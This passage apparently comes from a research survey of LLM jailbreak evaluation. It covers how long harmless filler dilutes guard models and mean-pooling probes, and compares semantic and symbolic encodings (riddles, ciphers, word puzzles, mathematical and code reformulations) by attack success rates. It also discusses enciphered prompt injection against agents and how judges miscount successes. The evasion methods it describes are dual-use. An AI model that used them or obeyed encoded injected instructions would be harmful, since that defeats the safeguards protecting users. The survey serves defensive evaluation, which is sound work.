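Real guard models usually read the whole text and return a label, rather than scoring each task and averaging the scores. Harmless text can still weaken detection. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages inside Wikipedia text and ran 13 open guard models on the result. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 66% of the harmful samples at a total length of 256 words and 14.5% at about 32,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B fell much less, from 84% to 69%.

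Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful passage, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection across the guards fell from 85% to 68% with this filler, and from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models asked to pick out harmful sentences. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents made guard models reverse some of their judgments.

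The guards still did better than a strict average over words would. When harmful text made up less than 0.5% of the words, such an average would be close to zero, but the guards flagged about 32% of the harmful prompts. Their behaviour lies somewhere between averaging and taking the maximum. These texts are much longer than Tian and Tandon's queries, which had at most 120 tokens, so the figures don't show how well a guard would detect one harmful task among six short ones.

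Some filters do average. A simple activation probe scores the model's internal state at every token and takes the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on requests placed alongside whole code repositories:

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
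|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, default version | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, version with 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

(Heads are separately learned scores that the probe adds together.) Taking the mean missed almost every attack. Taking the maximum over single tokens caught nearly all of them, but one version also flagged most harmless prompts. The compromise in the last row averages scores over short windows to smooth out stray high ones, then takes the highest average.

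Training on long prompts can also fix a weighted average. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88% of these attacks after training on short prompts alone and 1.3% after training on long ones as well. Kramár and colleagues report, however, that the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes other designs that give more weight to tokens or windows with high scores without relying on a single maximum.

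One argument for keeping the plain mean is that changing the threshold may be enough to stop these attacks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that averages harm scores, and appending eight harmless sentences raised the attack success rate to 90%. The paper attributes this to the threshold, because the diluted prompts still scored well above ordinary harmless ones. After the researchers reset the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every attack they tried, with up to 256 added sentences.

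That result may depend largely on the choice of filler. With enough padding, the average approaches the filler's own score, which was above the new threshold. The detector would presumably also flag the filler alone, without a harmful request. A second fix avoids this problem by giving low-scoring text almost no weight, so the score stayed the same however much padding the researchers added.

### The price of scoring every part

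Taking the maximum score across a prompt's parts gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless prompts with five parts and 87% of those with 100.

Chen and colleagues measured this by cutting texts into pieces, running the guard on each piece, and flagging the text if any piece was flagged. With 512-word pieces, false alarms rose from 14% for texts of a single piece to 35% for texts of 64 pieces. With 64-word pieces, the longest texts had 512 pieces and a false alarm rate of 75%. The researchers had already removed filler passages that guards flagged, so the rates might be higher for unscreened documents. They reduced the problem by choosing the piece size according to the text's length, but this still raised false alarms from 17% to 29% on their main test, and it used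 about three times as many tokens as a single pass on the longest texts.

Developers already recommend scanning in pieces for some tools. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer prompts and scan every segment. (This model detects the wording of jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects.)

But cutting a prompt by length doesn't necessarily separate its tasks. In the worked case, the filter received five cleanly separated parts, one of which was the target request in its original words. Tian and Tandon's queries merged the tasks into connected prose, so a cut could fall in the middle of the request, and the rewritten request might score well below 0.9 even when intact. Taking the maximum score also wouldn't help if each part looked harmless and the harm was clear only from the combination. A filter that scores the parts therefore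 also needs to score the whole prompt.

The maximum is also only as good as the classifier that scores the parts. If the classifier scores a harmful request too low on its own, an attacker needs no covers to get it past the filter. Llama Guard 3 8B gave almost all of the 100 JailbreakBench requests a high score, but one scored below 0.103 without covers. In Chen and colleagues' more varied collection, it missed about a third of the harmful samples even at the shortest length.

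## Semantic and symbolic encodings compared

A carrier, unlike a cover, hides part of the request, which it can convey in two ways. A *semantic encoding* conveys a hidden word by its meaning, through a description or context, while a *symbolic encoding* uses a rule on characters, positions or notation.

In the umbrella question, the clue "a folding canopy that keeps off the rain" is a semantic encoding. Writing the word backwards, as in "Who invented the allerbmu?", is a symbolic encoding, and so is asking who invented the third item in the list "teapot, ladder, umbrella, candle".

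### Where the line runs

Two checks distinguish semantic from symbolic encodings in clear cases. The first is to replace the hidden word with a nonsense word such as "flimbrop". A symbolic rule such as reversing the letters still works, but no description can lead to a word that has no meaning. The second is to translate the prompt into French. A description of an umbrella now leads to "parapluie", while undoing the letter reversal still gives "umbrella".

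A rule has one correct answer, and a model that misapplies it usually produces gibberish, whereas a description can fit several words, so a model might arrive at "parasol" and answer a related question. The two kinds of encoding also conceal different amounts. The list above contains the word "umbrella" and hides only its link to the question, so a keyword filter would still find it.

Many real puzzles mix semantic and symbolic encodings. A practical way to classify a puzzle is to delete one kind of information and see whether a solver can still find the word.

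The crossword clue "Folding canopy that keeps off the rain (8)" is mainly semantic, because a solver can get "umbrella" from the description alone, whereas the letter count alone fits thousands of words. The count only helps the solver reject "parasol", which has seven letters. A cryptic crossword clue is a hybrid of semantic and symbolic encoding, because it usually contains both a definition and an operation on letters.

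Most riddles are semantic, such as "What goes up when the rain comes down?" But "What begins with T, ends with T and has tea in it?" combines two clues about spelling with one about teapots, and most people need all three to solve it.

Program code can be a symbolic encoding, a semantic encoding, or neither. A line of code that reverses a string is symbolic. A function called "thing_that_keeps_off_rain" is semantic, because its name conveys the word "umbrella" by its meaning. Code that prints "Who invented the umbrella?" is neither, because it changes only the format and leaves the question readable.

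Calling an attack "mathematical" also doesn't specify whether it hides anything, or how. "umb + rella = x" is symbolic, because the solver joins two strings. "Let x be the inventor of the umbrella; find x" hides nothing. A problem about the overlap between the set of folding objects and the set of things that keep off rain is semantic, even though it uses set notation, because the solver has to infer the object from its properties.

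The two checks give different results for anagrams. "Bell arum" still contains the letters of "umbrella" when the surrounding prompt is translated, which suggests a symbolic encoding. But a solver could not recover the nonsense word "flimbrop" from its scrambled letters, because it couldn't tell which arrangement was correct. The solver needs a vocabulary but not the meanings of the words, so anagrams are best treated as symbolic.

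### Success rates by carrier

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 reproduced attacks against ten models, using requests from the public benchmark AdvBench and GPT-4o as the only judge. Holding these fixed removes much of the variation that makes published rates hard to compare. Averaged over the models, formal wrappers succeeded 66.0% of the time, contextual wrappers 60.1% and linguistic reframing 39.3%. Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

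The carrier classes do not separate semantic from symbolic encodings. A formal wrapper may hide nothing, and the obfuscation class contains both kinds of encoding. The averages also rest on few attacks, so the six-point gap between the three formal wrappers and the 11 contextual ones could easily change with a different selection.

The ranking also changes from model to model. On GPT-5.1, the newest of the ten, formal wrappers averaged 65.2% and obfuscation 26.0%. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, formal wrappers averaged 2.1%. It also had the lowest overall average, 9.13%. The overall averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 78.8% and 74.5%.

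Success rates can vary widely within a class of attacks, so a defender who saw only the class averages would miss the most effective ones. On GPT-5.1, two of the 11 obfuscation attacks succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. Both are variants of a method that has the model handle two tasks at once. If every attack counts equally in the class average, the other nine averaged only about 11%. GPT-OSS-120B completely resisted half of the 30 attacks, but one obfuscation attack succeeded 82% of the time and one contextual wrapper 51.1%. The remaining 28 averaged about 5%.

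Fang and colleagues suggest that training commercial assistants to handle code, queries and specifications reliably gives formal wrappers more to exploit, while developers can tune a research model such as GPT-OSS-120B more conservatively. They did not test this explanation, which would have to account for GPT-OSS-120B's failure against the one obfuscation attack.

### The one matched pair

Two of the 30 attacks come from the same method and differ mainly in how they convey the hidden words. SATA-MLM uses descriptive context, which makes it semantic. SATA-ELP uses positions in a list, which makes it symbolic. Fang and colleagues tested both on GPT-4o, once with the help of the original authors' code and once from the text of the paper alone:

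| Version | Semantic (SATA-MLM) | Symbolic (SATA-ELP) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.0% | 48.0% | 20.0 points |
| Reproduced with the original code | 88.0% | 64.4% | 23.6 points |
| Reproduced from the text alone | about 53.2% | 54.3% | about −1.1 points |

(The 53.2% comes from subtracting the stated gain from using the code, 34.8 points, from 88.0%.)

The semantic version does much better than the symbolic one in the first two rows, but the difference disappears in the last row. Access to the code raised the semantic version's success rate by 34.8 points and the symbolic version's by 10.1. Changing the implementation therefore affected the semantic result more than changing the encoding did in any row.

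Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced rate averaged only 0.26 points above the published one because overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the reproduced rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 above. The only matched pair, SATA-MLM and SATA-ELP, had the two largest overshoots and was therefore among the least precisely reproduced attacks.

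Fang and colleagues attribute the higher rates mainly to more reliable retries and a consistent focus on the main hidden word, which reduced invalid responses and early refusals. Both are features of the procedure around the encoding. They may help a semantic encoding more than a symbolic one, but the semantic version could also just have been better engineered. Comparing one pair on one model isn't enough to tell which, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

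Other attacks also depended on the code. Fang and colleagues built five attacks with and without it, and using it raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The gain was 48.6 percentage points for an elaborate multi-turn attack and about five for one based on a simple template. Someone who reimplements two attacks from their papers may therefore find that the simpler one succeeds more often because less can go wrong with it.

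### Riddles against nine symbolic encodings

Berezin and colleagues' tasks, written at three levels of difficulty, form a benchmark called PHRYGE, which allows a broader comparison. It applies ten encodings to four harmful requests at each level, for a total of 120 prompts. One encoding is a riddle, and the other nine, including Morse code, Base64 and letter-shift ciphers, apply rules to characters. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses and agreed with manual inspection on 92 of 100 samples.

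The following table averages the results over the four requests, with and without third-person framing, at the level where the prompt gives no hint:

| Model | Riddles | Average of the nine symbolic encodings | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 28% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 43% | 72% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 63% | 20% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45% | 18% | 54% |
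| Mistral-Nemo | 53% | 29% | 47% |

Riddles beat the average symbolic encoding on every model, but at least one symbolic encoding beat riddles on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The ranking also depends on the request. When the request was for a toxic message without third-person framing, riddles fell below the average of the other nine encodings on five of the six models.

Berezin and colleagues suggest that riddles do well because they convey the meaning indirectly, without explicit decoding steps. Their results for prompts with the answer printed can be used to test this explanation. Averaged over the six models, riddles succeeded 54% of the time without a hint, and symbolic encodings 25%. With the answer printed, the rates were 41% and 38%.

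The riddles' lead therefore nearly disappears once the model no longer has to find the word. If the lead came from models refusing suspicious-looking ciphers more often, it should have persisted, since the ciphers were still in the prompt. More likely, these models solved riddles more often than ciphers. If so, the lead should shrink as models get better at ciphers, unless they also refuse decoded words more readily than guessed ones.

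A partial hint should then have helped the symbolic encodings too, but it raised their average only from 25% to 28%, while riddles stayed at 54%. A small model may be unable to apply a cipher correctly even when it knows which one is used. Or the hint may have helped some models decode but also made them more cautious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The 120 prompts also provide limited data for comparing semantic and symbolic encodings. Only one of the ten encodings is semantic, and it hides words from only four requests. For Gemma 2 27B, four of the eight rates in the riddle average were 0% and two were 100%.

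Success rates also vary greatly among symbolic encodings. Berezin and colleagues tested three of them, but no riddles, on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, and the success rates against GPT-4o were 54%, 61% and 86%. That spread is wider than the gap in the matched pair. Rewriting the requests in the past tense, which hides no words, succeeded 82% of the time.

### Puzzles that combine both kinds

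Some attacks combine a semantic and a symbolic encoding. In *PUZZLED*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested word searches, anagrams and crosswords, with clues that give a word's length, its part of speech and an indirect description. They sent 520 AdvBench requests to five models and counted a response as a success if GPT-4o scored it at least 7 out of 10 for harm.

| Model | Best puzzle type | Success rate |
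|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Anagram | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Word search | 94.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Crossword | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | Anagram | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not named | 74.2% |

The five rates average 88.8%, but each is for the puzzle type that worked best on that model, chosen after the results were known. Any single puzzle type would average less, though each stayed above 75%. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the paper's text, it succeeded 79.2% of the time on GPT-4o instead of 86.7%.

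Every puzzle type combines a rule about letters with a description of at least one word, so these results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of encoding. The crossword type is the closest to purely symbolic, because it describes only one of the hidden words and leaves the model to work out the others from letter patterns. It was the most effective type on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is evidence against any claim that attacks on capable models need a description of each hidden word.

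Ahn and Lee also varied the number of hidden words from one to six on 100 requests. As they hid more words, success rose against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fell sharply against Llama 3.1 8B, most of all with crosswords. This is another example of the difficulty trade-off. Experiments with one and six hidden words could therefore rank the two models in opposite orders.

### Separating notation from meaning

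Studies of mathematical attacks come closest to isolating the effect of changing notation. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compared two ways of making a request look mathematical. In one, a fixed rule added symbols or split the text into pieces and arranged them as a formula, leaving the original words largely intact. In the other, a helper model rewrote the request as a coherent mathematical problem.

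Across eight models and the 159 requests of the benchmark HarmBench, the reformulated requests succeeded 46.3% of the time. Notation alone succeeded 11.0% of the time and the plain requests 10.0%. These averages cover different models, because Zhang and colleagues tested notation alone on only four of the eight. The comparison on those four, averaging the three versions of each method, is cleaner:

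| Model | Plain request | Notation alone | Reformulated as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 1.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 9.4% | 54.7% |

The gap is wider on the shared models, at about 56% versus 11%. Notation alone raised success on three models but reduced it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, possibly because the strange format prompted more refusals or made the request harder to follow.

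Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reformulation matters and the notation does not. Their experiment shows that notation by itself adds little, but it has no condition in which the helper model reformulates a request in ordinary prose, so it cannot rule out that notation contributes something once the meaning has changed. The two methods also gave the model different instructions for handling the problem, which could account for some of the gap.

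*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) describes the reverse check, which put harmful requests into formal logic and then replaced the predicate names with synonyms. The logical form stayed the same, but in most cases the rate of unsafe responses changed considerably. The model was evidently responding to both the words in the formula and its structure.

Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *EquaCode*, seem to contradict the finding that notation adds little. Their attack presents a request as an equation to solve and a piece of code to complete, and the request itself stays readable. By the definitions above, it is a change of format and of task rather than an encoding. They took it apart on 50 requests and six models:

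| Version | Average success | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Broken into parts in plain language | 17.3% | 0% |
| Equation only | 44.7% | 16% |
| Code only | 65.7% | 26% |
| Equation and code | 87.3% | 74% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of models. GPT-4o mini is the only model in both this experiment and the test of notation alone. On that model, the equation succeeded 16% of the time and the code 26%, while Zhang and colleagues' notation averaged 22.9%. The benchmarks and judges differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but the two studies' results for changing the format alone are broadly similar on this model.

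The two studies disagree more about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues report that the full EquaCode attack succeeded on 93.1% of AdvBench requests, whereas notation alone reached 1.5% in Zhang and colleagues' study. Mathematical symbols can't explain a difference that large. A plausible explanation is that under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the model mostly had to reassemble a text and respond to it, while EquaCode gives it a problem to finish, so the harmful content becomes the solution to a task rather than the answer to a question. Testing this would require giving the same model the same unfinished task in prose, code and mathematical notation.

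Liang and colleagues also report an average of 97.6% on five models that included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but only 17.9% on Llama 3.1 405B. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the same attack ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Newer models

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, newer models were more robust than older ones in OpenAI's line but not in Google's. With GPT-5, the three mathematical reformulations succeeded on 13% to 32% of requests, compared with 2.5% for the plain requests. OpenAI's input filter blocked some prompts before they reached the model, so these rates don't measure GPT-5's refusal training alone. On Gemini 3 Flash, the same reformulations succeeded 59% to 67% of the time, about as often as on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

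In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied 11 single-turn attacks to eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and templates had the highest success rates, along with wrappers and schemas (a category similar to Fang and colleagues' formal wrappers), while encodings succeeded less often.

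That order agrees with the results for GPT-5.1, but most of the effect came from the smaller models. The three with at most 31 billion parameters produced about 21 percentage points more unsafe responses under attack, which implies an average change near zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and refusals triggered by a jailbreak's appearance rather than its content.

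The newest models with cipher results are GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both tested in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026). The study covers prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker is not the user, so these attacks are not jailbreaks as defined here, but they test whether a model that can read a cipher also follows the instructions in it. GPT-6 Sol decoded 94.2% of the hidden instructions, the highest rate of the eight models, and 29.5% of attacks on it succeeded. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, decoded only 84.2%, but attacks on it succeeded more often (47.5%).

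Adding another layer of encryption increased attack success on three of the eight models and reduced it on the other five. By contrast, a second layer of encoding nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o in 2024. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy loss from complex ciphers shrank only gradually across Claude models, while the losses from role-play and other readable jailbreaks had mostly disappeared by Claude Sonnet 4.

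None of these studies tests semantic and symbolic encodings side by side on a current flagship model. Riddles usually beat ciphers on six models from 2024, and in one matched pair, the semantic encoding did better on GPT-4o when the researchers had the original code. These results support a limited ordering for older models, but not a general law that semantic encodings hide requests better than symbolic ones. If riddles led mainly because models could solve them, a model that decodes 94% of enciphered instructions may show little difference between the two kinds of encoding.

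Even on a fixed set of models, the ranking of attacks can depend on the test procedure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom, and that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks. A fair comparison of encodings would therefore hide the same words in the same prompt and give each version the same number of tries. It would also measure how often the model recovers harmless words from each encoding, so that an evaluator can tell whether an encoding succeeds because it hides the words better or because the model decodes it more easily.

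## What counts as a successful jailbreak

Cost per success is the total cost of an attack divided by the number of successes, so anyone who counts twice as many successes in the same responses will report half the cost. Published counts rest on at least four standards, from lenient to strict:

1. The model did not refuse.
2. The response contains harmful content.
3. The response answers the target request.
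4. The answer is usable, meaning specific and correct enough to act on.

### The standards applied to a harmless request

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse everything about umbrellas. Someone wants to know how to mend one, and asks "How do I mend a broken ____?" with the clue "something people carry in case of rain". The model could respond in several ways:

| Response | Not refused | Forbidden content | Answers the target | Usable |
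|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | no | no | no | no |
| Fills in "raincoat" and explains how to patch one | yes | no | no | no |
| Fills in "umbrella" and recounts its history | yes | yes | no | no |
| Advises soaking the broken rib in warm milk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explains how to splint the broken rib | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The raincoat answer shows how an auxiliary task can produce a false success. The model completes the harmless task and never addresses the forbidden subject. The same can happen with covers, where a model may alphabetise the fruit, translate the greeting and skip the question about the umbrella. An evaluator who only searches for refusal phrases will count both as successes.

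Refusal phrases can also be misleading. Under the labelling rules that Timm and colleagues wrote for their tests at FAR.AI, a response that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful content is a success, while one that opens with "Sure" and gives nothing harmful is a failure. Harmful answers to a different request also count as failures, as do answers to a version of the request that the jailbreak has simplified too far.

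The second standard assumes that the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak. Prompts like these make every attack appear to need fewer tokens per success.

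Stricter scoring began with *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which graded responses on how specific and convincing they were. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, it found that many published attacks produced responses that complied in form but were worse than responses to harmless prompts. HarmBench, from the same year, included a classifier trained to distinguish harmful responses from those that merely don't refuse.

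Papers still use different standards. Gibbs and colleagues counted any evident attempt to answer, which is close to the first standard, while Ahn and Lee used a harm score, which is closer to the second. The third standard corresponds to the "on target" factor in the decomposition given earlier. A figure for tokens per success must meet at least this standard to be useful, because an attacker gains nothing from instructions for a different task.

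### Checking an automated judge

Researchers rarely read thousands of responses themselves, so most use a language model to judge them, often without checking its accuracy. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) uses a single uncalibrated judge and acknowledges that its errors may bias the scores. It reports success rates of 17% for one attack and about 16% for another on the open model Vicuna 7B. Each attack was tested on about 100 requests, so judge error or chance could easily explain the difference.

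Timm and colleagues checked their judge. It has three evaluators, all using GPT-5.4-mini, that score each response from 0 to 1. One scores compliance, one scores relevance to the target request, and one scores the share of items on a checklist of harmful content that the response contains. A response counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist. The judge therefore applies the third standard directly and part of the fourth.

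Five members of the FAR.AI red team labelled 600 responses by hand, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. The two sets of human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both raters assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.80 measures how well people agreed with each other, so it limits what comparing the judge with one person's labels can show.

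The judge and the first human labels disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers labelled these again without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. The final counts were:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| People: failure | 8 | 346 | 354 |

After the review, the judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses. Its false-positive rate was 2.3% (it called 8 of 354 failures successes), and its false-negative rate was 23.6% (it missed 58 of 246 successes). Before the review, these rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. The judge's kappa with the human labels, calculated from the counts, rose from about 0.71 to about 0.77.

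The first of those two kappas is fairer to compare with the 0.80 between people. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so every label they changed raised the judge's agreement with the human labels, and errors that the judge and the first labeller shared stayed in the data.

The sampling also affects the two error rates. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied 400 of the 600 responses, the researchers chose about equal numbers that the judge had marked as successes and as failures. In ordinary testing, the judge marks far fewer than half of responses as successes, so this sample would overstate the false-positive rate and understate the false-negative rate. The other 200 responses came from a random audit of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had a false-positive rate of 1%.

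For technical requests, the labellers judged only whether a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. They were not experts in chemistry or biology, and nobody in this exercise checked whether the answers were correct.

### How judge errors change the apparent cost

If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate that a judge will report on average is, in the formula Chouldechova and colleagues use,

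$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of real successes that the judge catches, which is 76.4% for the FAR.AI judge. FPR is the false-positive rate, 2.3%. For an attack that truly succeeds 30% of the time, the judge catches 22.9 of every 100 attempts and wrongly adds 1.6, so it reports about 24.5%. The same calculation at other rates gives:

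| True success rate | Reported rate | Apparent cost per success, as a multiple of the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.8% | 1.28 |
| 30% | 24.5% | 1.22 |
| 9% | 9.0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.04 |

When the true success rate is above about 9%, the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports, so the attack appears to need more tokens per success than it does. At a true rate of 30%, the overestimate is 22%. Below about 9%, false successes outnumber missed ones and the attack appears to need too few tokens, an error that grows without limit as the true rate falls. At a true rate of 1%, the judge would catch 76 of the 100 real successes in 10,000 attempts and add about 228 false ones. Three of every four reported successes would be wrong, and the attack would appear to need about a third of the tokens per success that it really does.

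False positives matter most for well-defended models. In the random audit, the judge flagged two of GPT-5.5's 100 responses as jailbreaks, but the final human labels identified none. Dividing the cost of those 100 attempts by two would give a cost per jailbreak even though no attempt succeeded.

An evaluator can solve the formula for $\alpha$ to correct a reported rate, but at low rates the correction is too uncertain to be much use. The 95% confidence interval for the FAR.AI judge's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so a reported rate of 3% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 2.5%, even if the true-positive rate is exactly right. Having people read every response that the judge flags works better. In the example of 10,000 attempts, they would read about 304 responses and discard the false positives. They would not see the 24 successes that the judge missed, so the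 estimated tokens per success would be about 31% too high, compared with about a third of the true figure without the human check.

Timm and colleagues count only universal jailbreaks, which in their tests must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. This largely avoids false positives, because a few scattered errors cannot lift a useless attack to 75%. However, a good attack can fall below the threshold if some of its successes are missed. If errors were spread evenly across requests, an attack that truly worked 90% of the time would have a reported rate of only 69%, and an attack would need a true rate of about 98% to reach the threshold.

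The judge missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber, so the threshold was in effect higher in biology. Timm and colleagues accept that their tests may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted, which would make their dollar estimates too high. They argue that this does not change how the models compare, because the judge missed similar shares of the successes for the two models with many successes (25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for Grok 4.3).

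### The jailbreak tax

A judge that measured the third standard perfectly could still overcount usable answers. Grading a harmful answer for correctness takes expertise that both the judge and the evaluator may lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then attacked the models and graded their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention bombs and similar things, which triggered the model's own refusals.

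They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that is lost under attack:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, before the researchers make it refuse. JailUtil is the share of non-refusal responses that are correct. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from how likely the model is to answer.

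The eight attacks varied widely in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. On a set of school maths problems, PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91%, close to the largest loss Nikolić and colleagues report, 92%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, and one that simply reversed the instruction to refuse did not reduce it at all. How often an attack got past the refusal did not predict how much accuracy fell. PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

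Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. A jailbreak that removes 91% of that accuracy leaves about 8.5% of the answers correct, so an attacker needs about 12 times as many tokens to get a correct answer as to get a response that isn't a refusal. The attacker also has to know which answers are correct. In one example, a model explained its working at length and arrived at 7 when the right answer was 20.

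Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the drop in accuracy under jailbreaks was no smaller in the larger models. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in Claude models, where accuracy fell by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 but 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. At that setting, Opus 4.6 under attack still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without an attack on all five sets of biology and science questions.

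The choice of attacks may explain some of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates and encodings, so the prompt always contained the full question, which a capable enough model could recover. When another model rewrites the prompt, it may lose or blur part of the question, and the target model can't restore what is missing, however capable it is. But Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in some of their attacks to leave the question unchanged, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Claude models also span several generations, while the three Llama models differ mainly in size. Zhu and colleagues also kept only the best of ten prompts for each jailbreak, which reduces the measured loss.

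In the newer result, the average loss across all the Claude models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Timm and colleagues cite the newer result as showing that the tax disappears as models improve, which goes further than this evidence. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on degraded answers when they argue that a model is safe, which follows even if some tax remains.

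For short questions, Haiku 4.5's relative accuracy loss of 33.1% raises the number of tokens per correct answer by about 49%, and Opus 4.6's loss of 7.7% raises it by about 8%. Both effects are small compared with the threefold error that the judge's false positives cause when the true success rate is 1%. An evaluator with limited time to test a capable, well-defended model should therefore check the judge first.

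### Why rates from different papers rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates.

A comparison on Llama 2 13B fails the first condition. One method, which varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. The first method sampled 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG sampled only one response from its final prompt. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The two rates are therefore weak evidence about which attack is better. They also leave out the effort behind each result, such as the 500 steps GCG's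 search took.

Repeating a plain request can do about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature (the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random). At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

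In a related experiment, raising the temperature barely changed the success rate of single tries, which stayed around 20% except at the highest settings. But it gave more requests a small chance of success, and these chances add up over many tries. Reporting only the best of many tries could make this look like a weakness created by the sampling settings.

Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a valid comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two models that are equally vulnerable, at a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both:

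| | Real successes caught | Failures called successes | Reported rate |
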